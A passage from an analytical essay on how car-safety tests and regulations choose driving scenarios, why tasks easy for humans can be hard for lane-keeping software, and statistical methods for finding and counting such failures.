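The data on the Duke drifts can't show whether the cause was a weak cue, a high threshold or a function operating outside its intended conditions, since the car does nothing in all three cases. Recording where the software located the road edge and whether the function was active would distinguish between them. The public filings on Waymo's closed lanes don't establish whether recognition or priorities were at fault. Even if every car failed to recognise the closure, the cause could have been too few training examples or no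 understanding of what the cones meant.

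## How official driving tests choose scenarios, and what a pass leads people to expect

European car-safety tests now include the kind of slow drift that the Duke cars often failed to respond to. But people still choose the scenarios and decide what counts as a pass. The laboratory also does so few runs that an unreliable car could pass.

### Euro NCAP's drift tests

In the July 2026 version of its lane departure protocol, Euro NCAP sends a car toward a road edge of grass or gravel on the passenger side. The test combines six forward speeds, from 50 to 100 km/h in steps of 10, with six sideways speeds, from 0.2 to 0.7 metres a second in steps of 0.1, for a total of 36 combinations. The car has to steer itself back before its front tyre is more than 10 centimetres over the edge. It would cross those 10 centimetres in about 0.14 seconds at the highest sideways speed and half a second at the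 lowest.

The testers turn off any function that steers continuously, so the result depends on the emergency function that runs in the background. The cars in the Duke drifts travelled at about 56 km/h, which is within this range of forward speeds. If they moved sideways at 0.8 metres a second, they drifted slightly faster than any car in the Euro NCAP tests. A function that works only above 64 km/h would fail a third of the combinations.

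Euro NCAP's *LSS Test Protocol*, an older document, describes drift crashes as "relatively easy to avoid" with lane support. That is a human judgement about what is hard for a machine, and it looks optimistic given how the five 2017 cars performed in NHTSA's drift tests.

#### Five runs out of 36

Before testing starts, the manufacturer tells Euro NCAP which combinations the car will pass. It can base these predictions on simulations or give no evidence for them. Euro NCAP then randomly draws three of these combinations from a standard range and two from an extended range, and the laboratory drives them. The laboratory doesn't normally drive any above 80 km/h because of the risk of damage or injury, so for those the manufacturer supplies simulations or data from its own track.

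The random draw is a good feature, because nobody can concentrate the runs on combinations that look hard. But three runs say little about how often a car fails. Suppose a manufacturer claims a pass everywhere without evidence, and the car actually responds only half the time, as the Duke cars did. These are its chances in the standard range:

| Runs passed | Probability | Share of the claimed score that the car keeps |
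|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 37.5% | 67% |
| 1 or 0 of 3 | 50% | 0% |

This very unreliable car would have a 50% chance of keeping at least two-thirds of its score. A car that failed 10% of the time would have a 73% chance of keeping the full score. The protocol also doesn't require testing a second car of the same model, so it would not reveal differences like those between the three Teslas at Duke.

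#### Good light and a clean edge

The laboratory tests take place on dry, even tarmac in daylight, without strong shadows. Visibility must exceed one kilometre, and the car may not drive toward or away from direct sun. The tests therefore mostly exclude edges that are faint because of rain, glare or darkness.

Euro NCAP covers such conditions with what it calls robustness layers. Four apply to road-edge drifts: unusual edges or lines, bad weather, darkness and glare. Together they are worth 0.5 of the 5 points. The manufacturer mostly has to show with data from ordinary driving that the function still works, although Euro NCAP can ask the laboratory to test it in darkness and with different types of line.

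In frontal collision tests, the laboratory itself makes the scene harder. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has separate parts on clutter, obstructions and glare in these tests, with 19 pages on clutter alone. Its part on lane departures covers only oncoming and overtaking vehicles. The extra checks make sense for frontal collisions because clutter can hide a pedestrian. A laboratory could also make a road edge fainter without adding anything to the scene, which might be a harder test for a lane-keeping function.

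### American lane tests

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added lane-keeping assistance to the US programme that tests new cars and recommends safety features to buyers. NHTSA later postponed the start of this change from model year 2026 to model year 2027.

The programme's older test covers only warnings. In a 2013 NHTSA record, a Ford Fusion passed on both sides with a continuous white line, a dashed yellow line and Botts dots (small raised markers).

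The 2013 result was for a lane departure warning. NHTSA's later tests, in which the 2017 Fusion missed slow drifts, were of steering correction in a newer car, so the two results don't conflict. But a buyer who knew only that the Fusion had passed a lane departure test would probably not have expected those misses.

### Two models of a competent driver

Rules for self-driving cars rely more on a comparison with people. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving on certain roads. It requires them to minimise risks at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. Separate UN rules cover driver assistance like Autopilot, where the driver always remains responsible.

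Regulators have to turn the comparison into numbers to apply it. The 2021 version of Regulation 157 on Lexploria has a rule on vehicles that cut in, and one of its conditions is that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An annex also contains two reference drivers, mathematical models for estimating whether a person could have prevented a crash. They cover three scenarios: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, or a vehicle ahead brakes.

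*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. It used 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer avoided it by braking. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from a computer reconstruction and used each model to determine when to brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

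The first model ignores the other vehicle until it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then needs 1.15 seconds to react, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. If the other vehicle moves sideways at a steady *v* metres a second, it has therefore moved at least

*0.375 + 1.15v metres*

by the time the model brakes. That is about 1 metre for a slow lane change at 0.5 metres a second, but 2.7 metres for a fast one at 2 metres a second. A person who saw a vehicle swerve into the lane would presumably react to its speed as well as its position.

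This model braked in 34 events, later than the volunteer in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds across all 34. It crashed in three events, all with a fast sideways movement. The second model predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It never crashed, but it braked before the volunteer in 28 of 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds across all 38. In one event, it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

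The comparison favours the volunteers because the researchers chose events in which the volunteers had avoided a crash. The effect is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or worse drivers than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have done at least as well as the volunteers.

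The choice of driver model can affect whether an automated car passes. In three of the 38 events, one official model of a competent driver crashed and the other did not. An authority using the first model could excuse a car for a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided, while one using the second might blame a car for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

Both models can only brake, so they can't be used to judge whether a competent driver would have stayed out of the gore in Mountain View or steered back from a road edge. All three scenarios also involve another vehicle doing something sudden, which is when an attentive person is most likely to need quick reactions.

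### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving. One of the new texts is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN News (2026) reported that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles on the road and report how the vehicles perform.

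Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules contain no fixed test procedures. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an authority or assessor reviews it. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

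Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also lets manufacturers choose how to define a competent driver. They may use a reference driver, a standard of behaviour or a combination of approaches, as long as they explain their choice. The guidance does not treat any approach as better than the others.

This freedom could help with the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. A manufacturer that knows its software has trouble with gaps between cones can test hundreds of cone layouts, which no general list of scenarios would include. But the manufacturer can also miss a weakness, and a reviewer who sees only the manufacturer's evidence may miss it too.

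Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised a related objection to the draft. It called the comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient "without objective evaluation criteria" and warned that a safety case could become mere paperwork unless an independent assessor reviews it. That risk is a particular concern in the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears.

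The new rules don't automatically apply there. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that signed the relevant agreement are expected to start a process for adopting the global version, but one that decides against it only has to give its reasons.

### Triggering conditions

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) comes closest to addressing what is hard for a particular machine. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software have reached their limits. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", which are features of a scenario that can set off dangerous behaviour because of such a limit. Examples are the worn line next to a clearer one in Mountain View and a pole in an alley with no hard road edge on the map.

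The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Engineers try to make the known hazardous ones safe and to find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is acceptable. They use human judgement mainly to decide where to search. They can start from the system's design, earlier failures or recorded driving, but a list based only on what experts find difficult to drive will probably miss the quiet road edge.

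These tests and rules differ considerably in how they treat a gradual drift:

| Test or rule | Gradual drift off the road | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | Yes, toward grass or gravel | Up to five laboratory runs, plus the manufacturer's predictions and data |
| US lane departure warning test, 2013 record | Only toward lines and raised markers | Passes by one car |
| Reference drivers in Regulation 157 | No | Simulations of three braking scenarios |
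| UN Regulation No. 185 | Left to the safety case | The manufacturer's evidence, reviews and monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | If engineers identify it as a risk | Analysis and tests that the engineers choose |

### The case for a human benchmark

Many people want self-driving cars to see at least as well as human drivers do. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" that would require the cars to detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. The question mentioned no cost, which makes the test easier to support. In the same survey, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones, while only 3% wanted less strict ones.

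A human benchmark also protects people whom an average leaves out. If a driverless car hits someone whom any sober driver would have avoided, the fleet's 82% reduction in injury crashes is little comfort to the victim, and the company would struggle to explain why it let the car drive there. The benchmark also limits what anyone can demand of the car, since some crashes are unavoidable for people and machines alike.

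These are good reasons to judge failures against the benchmark, but they don't make it a good guide to finding failures. A tester who asks where a careful driver would have to concentrate will think of sharp bends, fog and cars cutting in, and may overlook situations that people find easy. Records of human crashes have a similar gap, since people rarely drive into a closed lane because they don't understand a row of cones.

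Scenarios that are hard for people still belong in a test, because machines often fail at them too, but the test should also include scenarios that people find easy. Suppose a car fails in 10% of 200 scenarios that are hard for people and in 2% of 800 that are easy, which makes 20 failures in hard scenarios and 16 in easy ones. A hard scenario is five times as likely to reveal a failure, but testing only the hard ones would miss 16 of the 36 failures, or 44%.

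### What people infer from a success or failure

A test result also affects what people expect in scenarios that nobody tested. With human drivers, such inferences are often reasonable. Suppose half of all drivers are skilled, and they differ from the others as follows:

| | Skilled driver | Unskilled driver |
|---|---|---|
| Manages a sharp bend | 90% | 10% |
| Corrects a slow drift | 99% | 60% |

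Before seeing someone drive, we would expect them to correct a drift about 80% of the time. If they manage the bend, that rises to 95%. If they fail to correct a drift, the chance that they can manage the bend falls from 50% to 12%, so failing at something easy is strong evidence that a person can't manage something harder. But if a car handles bends and drifts with two unrelated functions, its result on one may be almost no help in predicting its result on the other.

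Experiments suggest that people reason about machines much as they do about drivers. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with an imperfect automated aid. The aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more often, and so performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had a similar effect.

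In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and from its successes on tasks that are hard for humans. In their field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that were less similar to what they expected, even when those answers were no less informative than other unhelpful ones.

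Such inferences can lead people to rely on a good system for tasks it does badly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use one answer to judge whether another question will be answered correctly. These judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them. But when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This is probably because people who see a capable model succeed become confident enough to rely on it where it fails.

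People's expectations still have some value. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024, *Nature*) compared the difficulty people expected with the errors of three families of language models on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions. The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, but even the larger and more heavily trained models made some errors at every level of difficulty. These models also gave more plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided answering, and people checking the answers often overlooked the mistakes.

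People's expectations were therefore useful for ranking questions but couldn't guarantee that the models would get the easy ones right. Current models make far fewer errors than the old ones in that study. But GPT-6.2 Astra still almost never solved about a dozen questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that people found easy, so there may still be no level of difficulty at which models are completely reliable.

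None of these four studies involved driving. If their results apply to driving, a driver who has watched a car take several sharp bends may pay less attention on a straight road, where the car may not correct a drift. A driver who has seen the car fail to correct a drift may stop using the system on bends it can handle. The first mistake is more dangerous with driver assistance, because the driver is the only backup.

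### From a track result to a safer car

Buyers may also expect a feature that passes a test to prevent crashes at about the rate the test suggests. Mehler, Gershon and Reimer (2023), in *Evaluating and Rating the Safety Benefits of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, report that the benefit on real roads is often lower than simulations and track tests imply. Roads and weather vary more than test conditions do, and drivers misunderstand features or switch them off.

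An IIHS study of cars that owners had taken to dealers for service found that the lane-keeping or lane departure functions were off in 49% of them. For lane departure warnings alone, the share that were off ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the brand. If a function works in every test but is off in half the cars, it can prevent at most about half the crashes it was designed for, assuming drivers who switch it off are otherwise similar to those who leave it on.

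Under Euro NCAP's rules, a car can score points in the lane departure tests only if the emergency function is on at the start of every journey and takes more than one quick push of a button to switch off. Mehler and colleagues would also give buyers ratings of the benefit observed on the road, alongside track results. Measuring that benefit takes time. Useful crash statistics on electronic stability control appeared about nine years after the first US cars had it.

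### Choosing scenarios by eye

People's judgements of safety also depend on what else is in the scene. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, 50 people watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The software scored a drive as a failure only if the car left its lane.

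Ratings were lower overall when there were obstacles, but the drop was significant only when the car left its lane. So the participants weren't simply marking down every busy scene.

Part of the drop may have been justified. In some drives the car hit an obstacle, which is worse than leaving an empty road, although both count as the same failure in the lane-keeping score. The drive with obstacles always came after the one without, and the two were separate test cases, so the order or the road may also have affected the ratings.

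Participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, although the software still steered and the car could leave the road. A tester in the driver's seat might similarly underrate a steering fault because they can brake.

A tester who picks scenarios by how dangerous they look will tend to choose drives where the car leaves its lane among obstacles and skip drives where it makes the same steering error on an empty road. This is a sensible way to rank errors by their consequences, but it doesn't show how often the software makes them. The empty road may even be the better test, because only the lane or road edge can prompt the car to steer back.

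Human viewers are more useful for deciding whether a run was safe. Anyone watching would have failed a car that ran a red light, but in one simulated drive the car did this and still passed because it had stayed in its lane.

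## Test methods that measure what is hard for the machine

A tester who wants to know which scenes are hard for a machine has to count its failures, including those in scenes that look easy to people. In 2018, Guo and colleagues found no common measure of how hard a scene is for an automated car, partly because each measure was tied to a particular model. If difficulty means how often a given system fails, any measure of it will depend on the system, but testers can still use the same methods on every system.

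### Varying one cue in small steps

Vision scientists measure what a person can see by showing the same pattern at many strengths, several times each, and plotting how often the person detects it. A tester can do the same with a car, for instance by making a road edge fainter in six steps and driving toward it 20 times at each step, with everything else unchanged.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied this procedure to vision-language models. The researchers presented each pattern ten times at each contrast, asked for a yes or no answer, and fitted the curve

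*P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)*

Here *P(c)* is the chance that the model detects contrast *c*, *α* sets where the curve rises, and *β* sets how steeply. Each curve was summarised by the contrast that the model detects half the time. Vision scientists call this the detection threshold, but it depends on both the detector's sensitivity and how strong the evidence must be for it to report a detection, so "50% point" is clearer here.

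The 50% point alone is not enough for a safety test. By the formula, 99% detection needs 6.6^(1/*β*) times the contrast at the 50% point, which is 1.9 times for a steep curve (*β* = 3) and 6.6 times for a shallow one (*β* = 1). Two lane detectors with the same 50% point could therefore perform very differently on a moderately worn line.

The formula also assumes that the model never reports a pattern at zero contrast, so it doesn't account for false alarms, which a car test must also count.

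Researchers can give people the same test, so that they measure human difficulty instead of guessing it. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to the responses of 19 people and eight image classifiers, using 300 images that ranged between a duck and a rabbit. It simulated 19 participants for each classifier to match the number of people, but each set of 19 still represents only one model.

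#### Paint, drifts and distance

In *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) recorded how well a Mobileye 6.0 camera system detected lanes on 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road, under six combinations of light and weather. They also had data on the retroreflectivity of the lane markings, which is how much of the headlights' light the paint sends back toward the car.

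Detection mostly moved out of the low-quality range as retroreflectivity rose from 120 to 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux. A road authority could use this range to decide when to repaint markings. The change was less clear in rain and on sharp bends, so a single threshold does not cover all conditions.

The road sections also differed in many ways besides their paint. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but still found better detection at higher speeds, perhaps because faster roads are better maintained. Repainting one test road in steps would give stronger evidence about the paint's effect, though only for that road.

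The drift tests by Wiacek and colleagues show why testers should check both sides of the car. The Ford Fusion missed the slowest drift on the left but corrected it on the right. The Toyota Prius passed at 0.2 and 0.3 metres a second on the right but went too far over the line on the left. Testing only one side would have given a misleading result for both cars.

The testers' procedure normally stops when a car fails, on the assumption that faster drifts are harder. If they had followed that rule strictly, they would have stopped the Fusion's left-side test at the first step and never found that the car could handle somewhat faster drifts. They also seem to have tested most speeds only once, which is not enough to plot a failure rate.

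The average result at each step can hide how much the runs differ. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) therefore measures both the average and the spread of a detector's performance as an object gets farther away. It reports the greatest distance at which the detector's confidence is consistently above a required level. The spread changed with distance in its tests, which covered clear daylight, daytime rain, and nighttime rain with and without streetlights.

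#### When the cue is not the problem

Testers can also miss the cause of a failure by varying the wrong condition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed recordings from production cars and sorted lane-keeping failures into perception, planning and control. In one sharp bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the outside, apparently because limits on its steering kept it from turning quickly enough, a problem that brighter lane markings would not have fixed.

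They also calculated how quickly the steering force has to change as a car enters a bend. At constant speed *v*, on a road whose banking hardly changes, the required rate is proportional to

*v³ × (change in curvature per metre)*

Driving 26% faster therefore doubles the required rate. A tester would probably find this problem by varying the speed or how abruptly the bend tightens, but would miss it by varying only the lane markings.

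Testing one variable at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Wang and colleagues found that faded lines caused more trouble in poor light, in bad weather or on complex road layouts. A tester can start with single cues and then combine the two or three that matter most.

### Searching simulations for failures

A search program runs many simulated scenarios and scores each by how close the system being tested came to failing. It then generates new scenarios similar to the worst ones and repeats the process. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

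Some searches also estimate how rare the failures are. Suppose each round keeps the worst 10% of scenarios and draws new ones from the original mix that are at least as bad. If the scenarios kept in the fifth round are all failures, then failures make up about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, of the original mix. Without a search, a tester would need about 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

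*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used simulation to estimate how often OpenPilot would fail, counting a failure when the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. Many failures involved heavy rain or direct sunlight on the camera, which made the software uncertain about lane boundaries and the vehicles ahead.

The researchers attributed the failures to the interface between perception and planning, although perception had at first seemed to be at fault. Presumably the planner did not respond cautiously enough when the perception software was uncertain. The researchers could look for the cause because OpenPilot's code is public. A search that treats the car as a black box can find such a failure but can't explain it.

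The search finds only the kinds of failures that its score measures. A car that drifts off an empty road onto grass may never come close to another vehicle, so a score based on time to collision could rate that run as safe. To find such drifts, the tester would have to score how far the car crosses the road edge. The program must also be able to vary the relevant features. If every simulated road has bright lines, the search won't reveal a problem with worn ones.

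### Learning from past failures

A third method uses a system's past errors to train a model that predicts where the system will fail. Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part, trained the failure predictor on the driving model's errors in the second, and evaluated both on the third. If they had trained both models on the first part, the predictor would have learned from unusually good driving, because a model makes fewer errors on examples it has already seen.

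The researchers tested the predictor by handing the riskiest scenes to a human driver. When the human drove 25% of the time, the safety gain compared with handing over at regular intervals was 19% under their strictest definition of failure (an error of 5 degrees in steering or 2 km/h in speed) and 154% under their loosest (10 degrees or 5 km/h). The predictor's measured benefit therefore depends heavily on how the researchers define failure.

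The driving model also failed often at intersections, partly because it wasn't given a route and couldn't determine which way the human driver would turn. A predictor trained on these errors learns to rate intersections as hard, even where the car could have driven safely in either direction.

#### Takeovers on test drives

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a predictor on occasions when BMW's research cars stopped driving themselves and a human took over. The predictor used only the car's state, such as its motion, and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted these takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

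The same group added camera images in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). The images helped identify difficult places such as crowded intersections several seconds ahead, while the state data captured sudden braking or swerving just before a takeover. The accuracy of predictions made seven seconds ahead rose to more than 85%, with a 20% false-alarm rate, on 14 hours of automated driving. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, the group used the car's planned paths instead, with data from more than 2,600 takeovers during more than six months of test drives.

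A 20% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for warning a driver. As an invented example, suppose a predictor scores 10,000 moments, and 100 of them are followed by a takeover. If the predictor flags 90% of those 100 moments and 20% of the rest, it gives 90 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones, so only about 4% of its warnings are right. The predictor is still useful to a tester, because the scenes it flags are about four times as likely to contain a failure as scenes picked at random.

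Takeovers can also bring human judgement back into the data. Some start automatically, but safety drivers start others when they think the scene is getting dangerous. A driver may take over at a busy intersection when the car didn't need it, and there may be no takeover when a background function misses a drift. The predictor would then partly learn what worries safety drivers.

Such a predictor can recognise only the kinds of situation it has seen before, as the Technical University of Munich (2021) acknowledged when it publicised the work. Testers should therefore spend some runs on scenes the predictor rates as safe. If the car fails there, the predictor has a blind spot, and the new failures can help correct it.

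#### Predicting failure from outside the system

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined whether a failure predictor needs access to a system's internal calculations. They tested one system that maps lanes and another that plans a path. Their measure is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

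| System | Predictor using internal calculations | Predictor using outputs or vehicle state |
|---|---|---|
| Lane mapping | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Path planning | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal calculations to the second predictor did not clearly improve its predictions for either system. An independent laboratory might therefore be able to build a good predictor without access to those calculations, as long as the manufacturer provides the lanes the software detects and the paths it plans.

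The lane predictor is still far from reliable. After it removed the 40% of images with the highest risk scores, the system failed on 23% of the rest. A failure meant the detected lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. The researchers also left out images where no detected lane matched a real one, so the results exclude some of the worst misses. A test for undetected road edges would have to count those images as failures.

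Wang and colleagues built a predictor of lane-keeping performance for road planners rather than testers. It uses the road's curvature and markings, the light, the weather and the car's speed. Lane keeping became noticeably riskier on bends with a radius below about 167 metres, and less reliable above about 61 mph. But they trained the predictor on recordings from many car models, so it describes a typical car and may be wrong about a particular model.

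### Repeating runs across cars and versions

If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
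| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation for larger numbers is 3 divided by the number of runs.

The 30 safe stops in the Duke bends were not fully independent, because they came from only three cars. Runs of one car share its camera, calibration and software. If *m* is the number of runs per car and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same car, *n* runs are worth about

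*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With ten runs per car and a correlation of only 0.1, 30 runs are worth about 16, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 10% to 17%. In the extreme case, each car always passes or always fails, as happened with the cones at Duke. Thirty runs on three cars are then worth only three, and up to 63% of cars of that model could fail.

Testing more cars is therefore usually better than repeating runs on the same car. But a tester can't tell from one run whether a car is inconsistent. Two runs on each of 15 cars would be a reasonable compromise if the tester can get that many.

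#### Differences between models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, give evidence that results from one car may not apply to another. Over 39,800 seconds of driving by 13 car models, they compared the lane status on each car's display with the confidence of a separate camera system on the same road. They had no record of when the lane lines were actually hard to detect, so they estimated this from how often these two signals and the driver's steering agreed.

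The displays showed the lane as "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. The figure was 46% for Toyota and Lexus, 44% for Hyundai and 79% for Honda, although the Honda data came from a single model. When the display wrongly showed a detected lane and the driver wasn't steering, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. A tester therefore can't treat the display as proof that the car has detected the lane.

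The car model alone predicted the display's status with a score of 0.73, on the same scale as the failure predictors above. Adding the light, markings, weather, traffic and road raised the score only to 0.80. Hyundai and Honda displays showed a lost lane more often on faded lines than on clear ones, but Toyota displays did so less often. A curve measured with one make could therefore predict the wrong trend for another.

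These results come from drives that the researchers deliberately chose for their difficulty. Their statistical model also assumes that errors in the signals are independent, although the same glare could affect both cameras. The researchers compared different car models, so the results can't show how much two cars of the same model differ.

#### Retesting after updates

Bauchwitz and Cummings argued that companies need to rethink wireless updates that can change safety-critical functions. Their three cars ran three software versions within 11 days, and Waymo's school bus failures began with an update. A test result therefore applies only to the software version tested until someone repeats the test on the next one.

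Detecting a change in the failure rate takes many runs. If an update raises the rate from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the tester does these runs on a track, the manufacturer might release another update before they are finished.

Simulation makes this easier because both versions can drive through exactly the same scenes. The tester can then examine the scenes where the result changed and repeat a smaller number on the track. The set should include scenes that earlier versions failed, to check that the failures haven't returned, and newly drawn scenes, since developers may have tuned the software to the old ones.

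### Dividing a test budget

Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 1% look hard and 99% look easy. It fails in 1% of the hard scenes and 5% of the easy ones:

| Type of scene | Encounters | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Easy | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |

A tester who uses all 100 runs on hard scenes will see one failure on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Either way, the tester learns nothing about the 495 failures in easy scenes. Moving half of the runs to easy scenes gives a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those failures.

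This assumes that all failures are equally bad. If a failure in a hard scene is much more harmful, it can make sense to test those scenes far more than their frequency suggests. To estimate the total expected harm as precisely as possible, the tester should divide the runs in proportion to

*w × s × √(p(1 − p))*

where *w* is the share of encounters, *s* is the harm per failure and *p* is the failure rate. In the example, the best split of 100 runs is:

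| Harm of a hard-scene failure, compared with an easy one | Share of expected harm from hard scenes | Runs on hard scenes | Runs on easy scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.2% | 0 or 1 | 99 or 100 |
| 100 times | 17% | 32 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 67% | 82 | 18 |

Even when a failure in a hard scene is 1,000 times as harmful as one in an easy scene, the calculation still assigns 18 runs to easy scenes. It requires estimates of the failure rates before the main test, so a tester could start with a small trial of both types of scenes and adjust the split as results come in.

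Severity should depend on what would happen if the car failed, not on how hard the scene looks. The gore area in Mountain View was probably easy for an attentive driver, but the failure there was fatal. A drift toward a concrete barrier deserves more test runs than a drift toward a flat field, even if both edges are equally hard for the car to detect.

### Objections

**There are too many easy scenes to test.** According to its documentation, Foretellix's *ELK lane departure*, a simulated emergency lane-keeping test, varies the car's speed from 10 to 150 km/h, its sideways speed from 0 to 1 metre a second, and the radius of its path from 2 to 1,500 metres, along with an angle and two distances. Ten values for each of the six settings would give a million combinations, although in some of them the values would contradict one another. The tester would still have to add different edges, paint,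 light and weather.

A tester can estimate how often the car fails without testing every possible scene. If 300 randomly drawn scenes produce no failure, the overall failure rate is probably below 1%, whether there are a thousand possible scenes or a billion. For this to work, each kind of scene has to be drawn about as often as the car would meet it on the road. A random sample can still miss a small group of scenes where the car always fails, so it helps to add a search for failures and a failure predictor.

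**Simulators may not reproduce faint cues.** This problem is more serious because a faint road edge may be what the tester wants to study. Ordinary digital images store only 256 levels of brightness per colour. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested 45 vision models with patterns from research on human vision. The researchers had to define the patterns in physical units of light because rounding errors in ordinary images are often larger than the faintest differences people can see. A simulator that produces ordinary images could erase a faint edge or make it artificially sharp.

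Simulators can also create dangers that don't exist on real roads. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* describes simulated speed bumps with edges so sharp that they damaged the car even at reasonable speeds.

A tester can check a simulator by repeating a few steps of a cue-variation test on a real track. If the car's 50% point for a faint edge is similar in the simulator and on the track, the simulator is probably good enough for that edge. If not, it may still be useful for testing what the car does after detection, such as whether it stops for floodwater it has already identified.

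**A test found by search may suit only one software version.** The search finds weaknesses in the version it is run on, so passing the same test after an update may show only that the developers fixed that case. Testers can vary the failed scene to see whether the fix works more broadly, and rerun the search on the new version. Because the search selects scenes for failure, they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

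### What people still have to decide

People have to define failure before anyone can count it, and a poor definition can hide problems, as when the simulated car passed despite running a red light. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of passes as well as failures.

They also have to judge severity. Crash data and physics can help estimate the injuries from hitting a barrier at a given speed, but they can't determine how many unnecessary steering corrections are acceptable to prevent one such crash. The drivers who would put up with the corrections, and the other road users a missed drift could hurt, should have a say in that.

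A test also cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable. Missing one drift in 100 may be tolerable for a backup function in a car with an attentive driver, but not for a driverless taxi with nobody to correct it. *Humanity's First Exam* requires success on every repeated try, which is also a choice about what failure rate to accept. Regulators should set the acceptable rate before they see the results and require enough runs to tell whether the car meets it. For a rate below 1%, that takes far more runs than the few in Euro NCAP's lane departure test.
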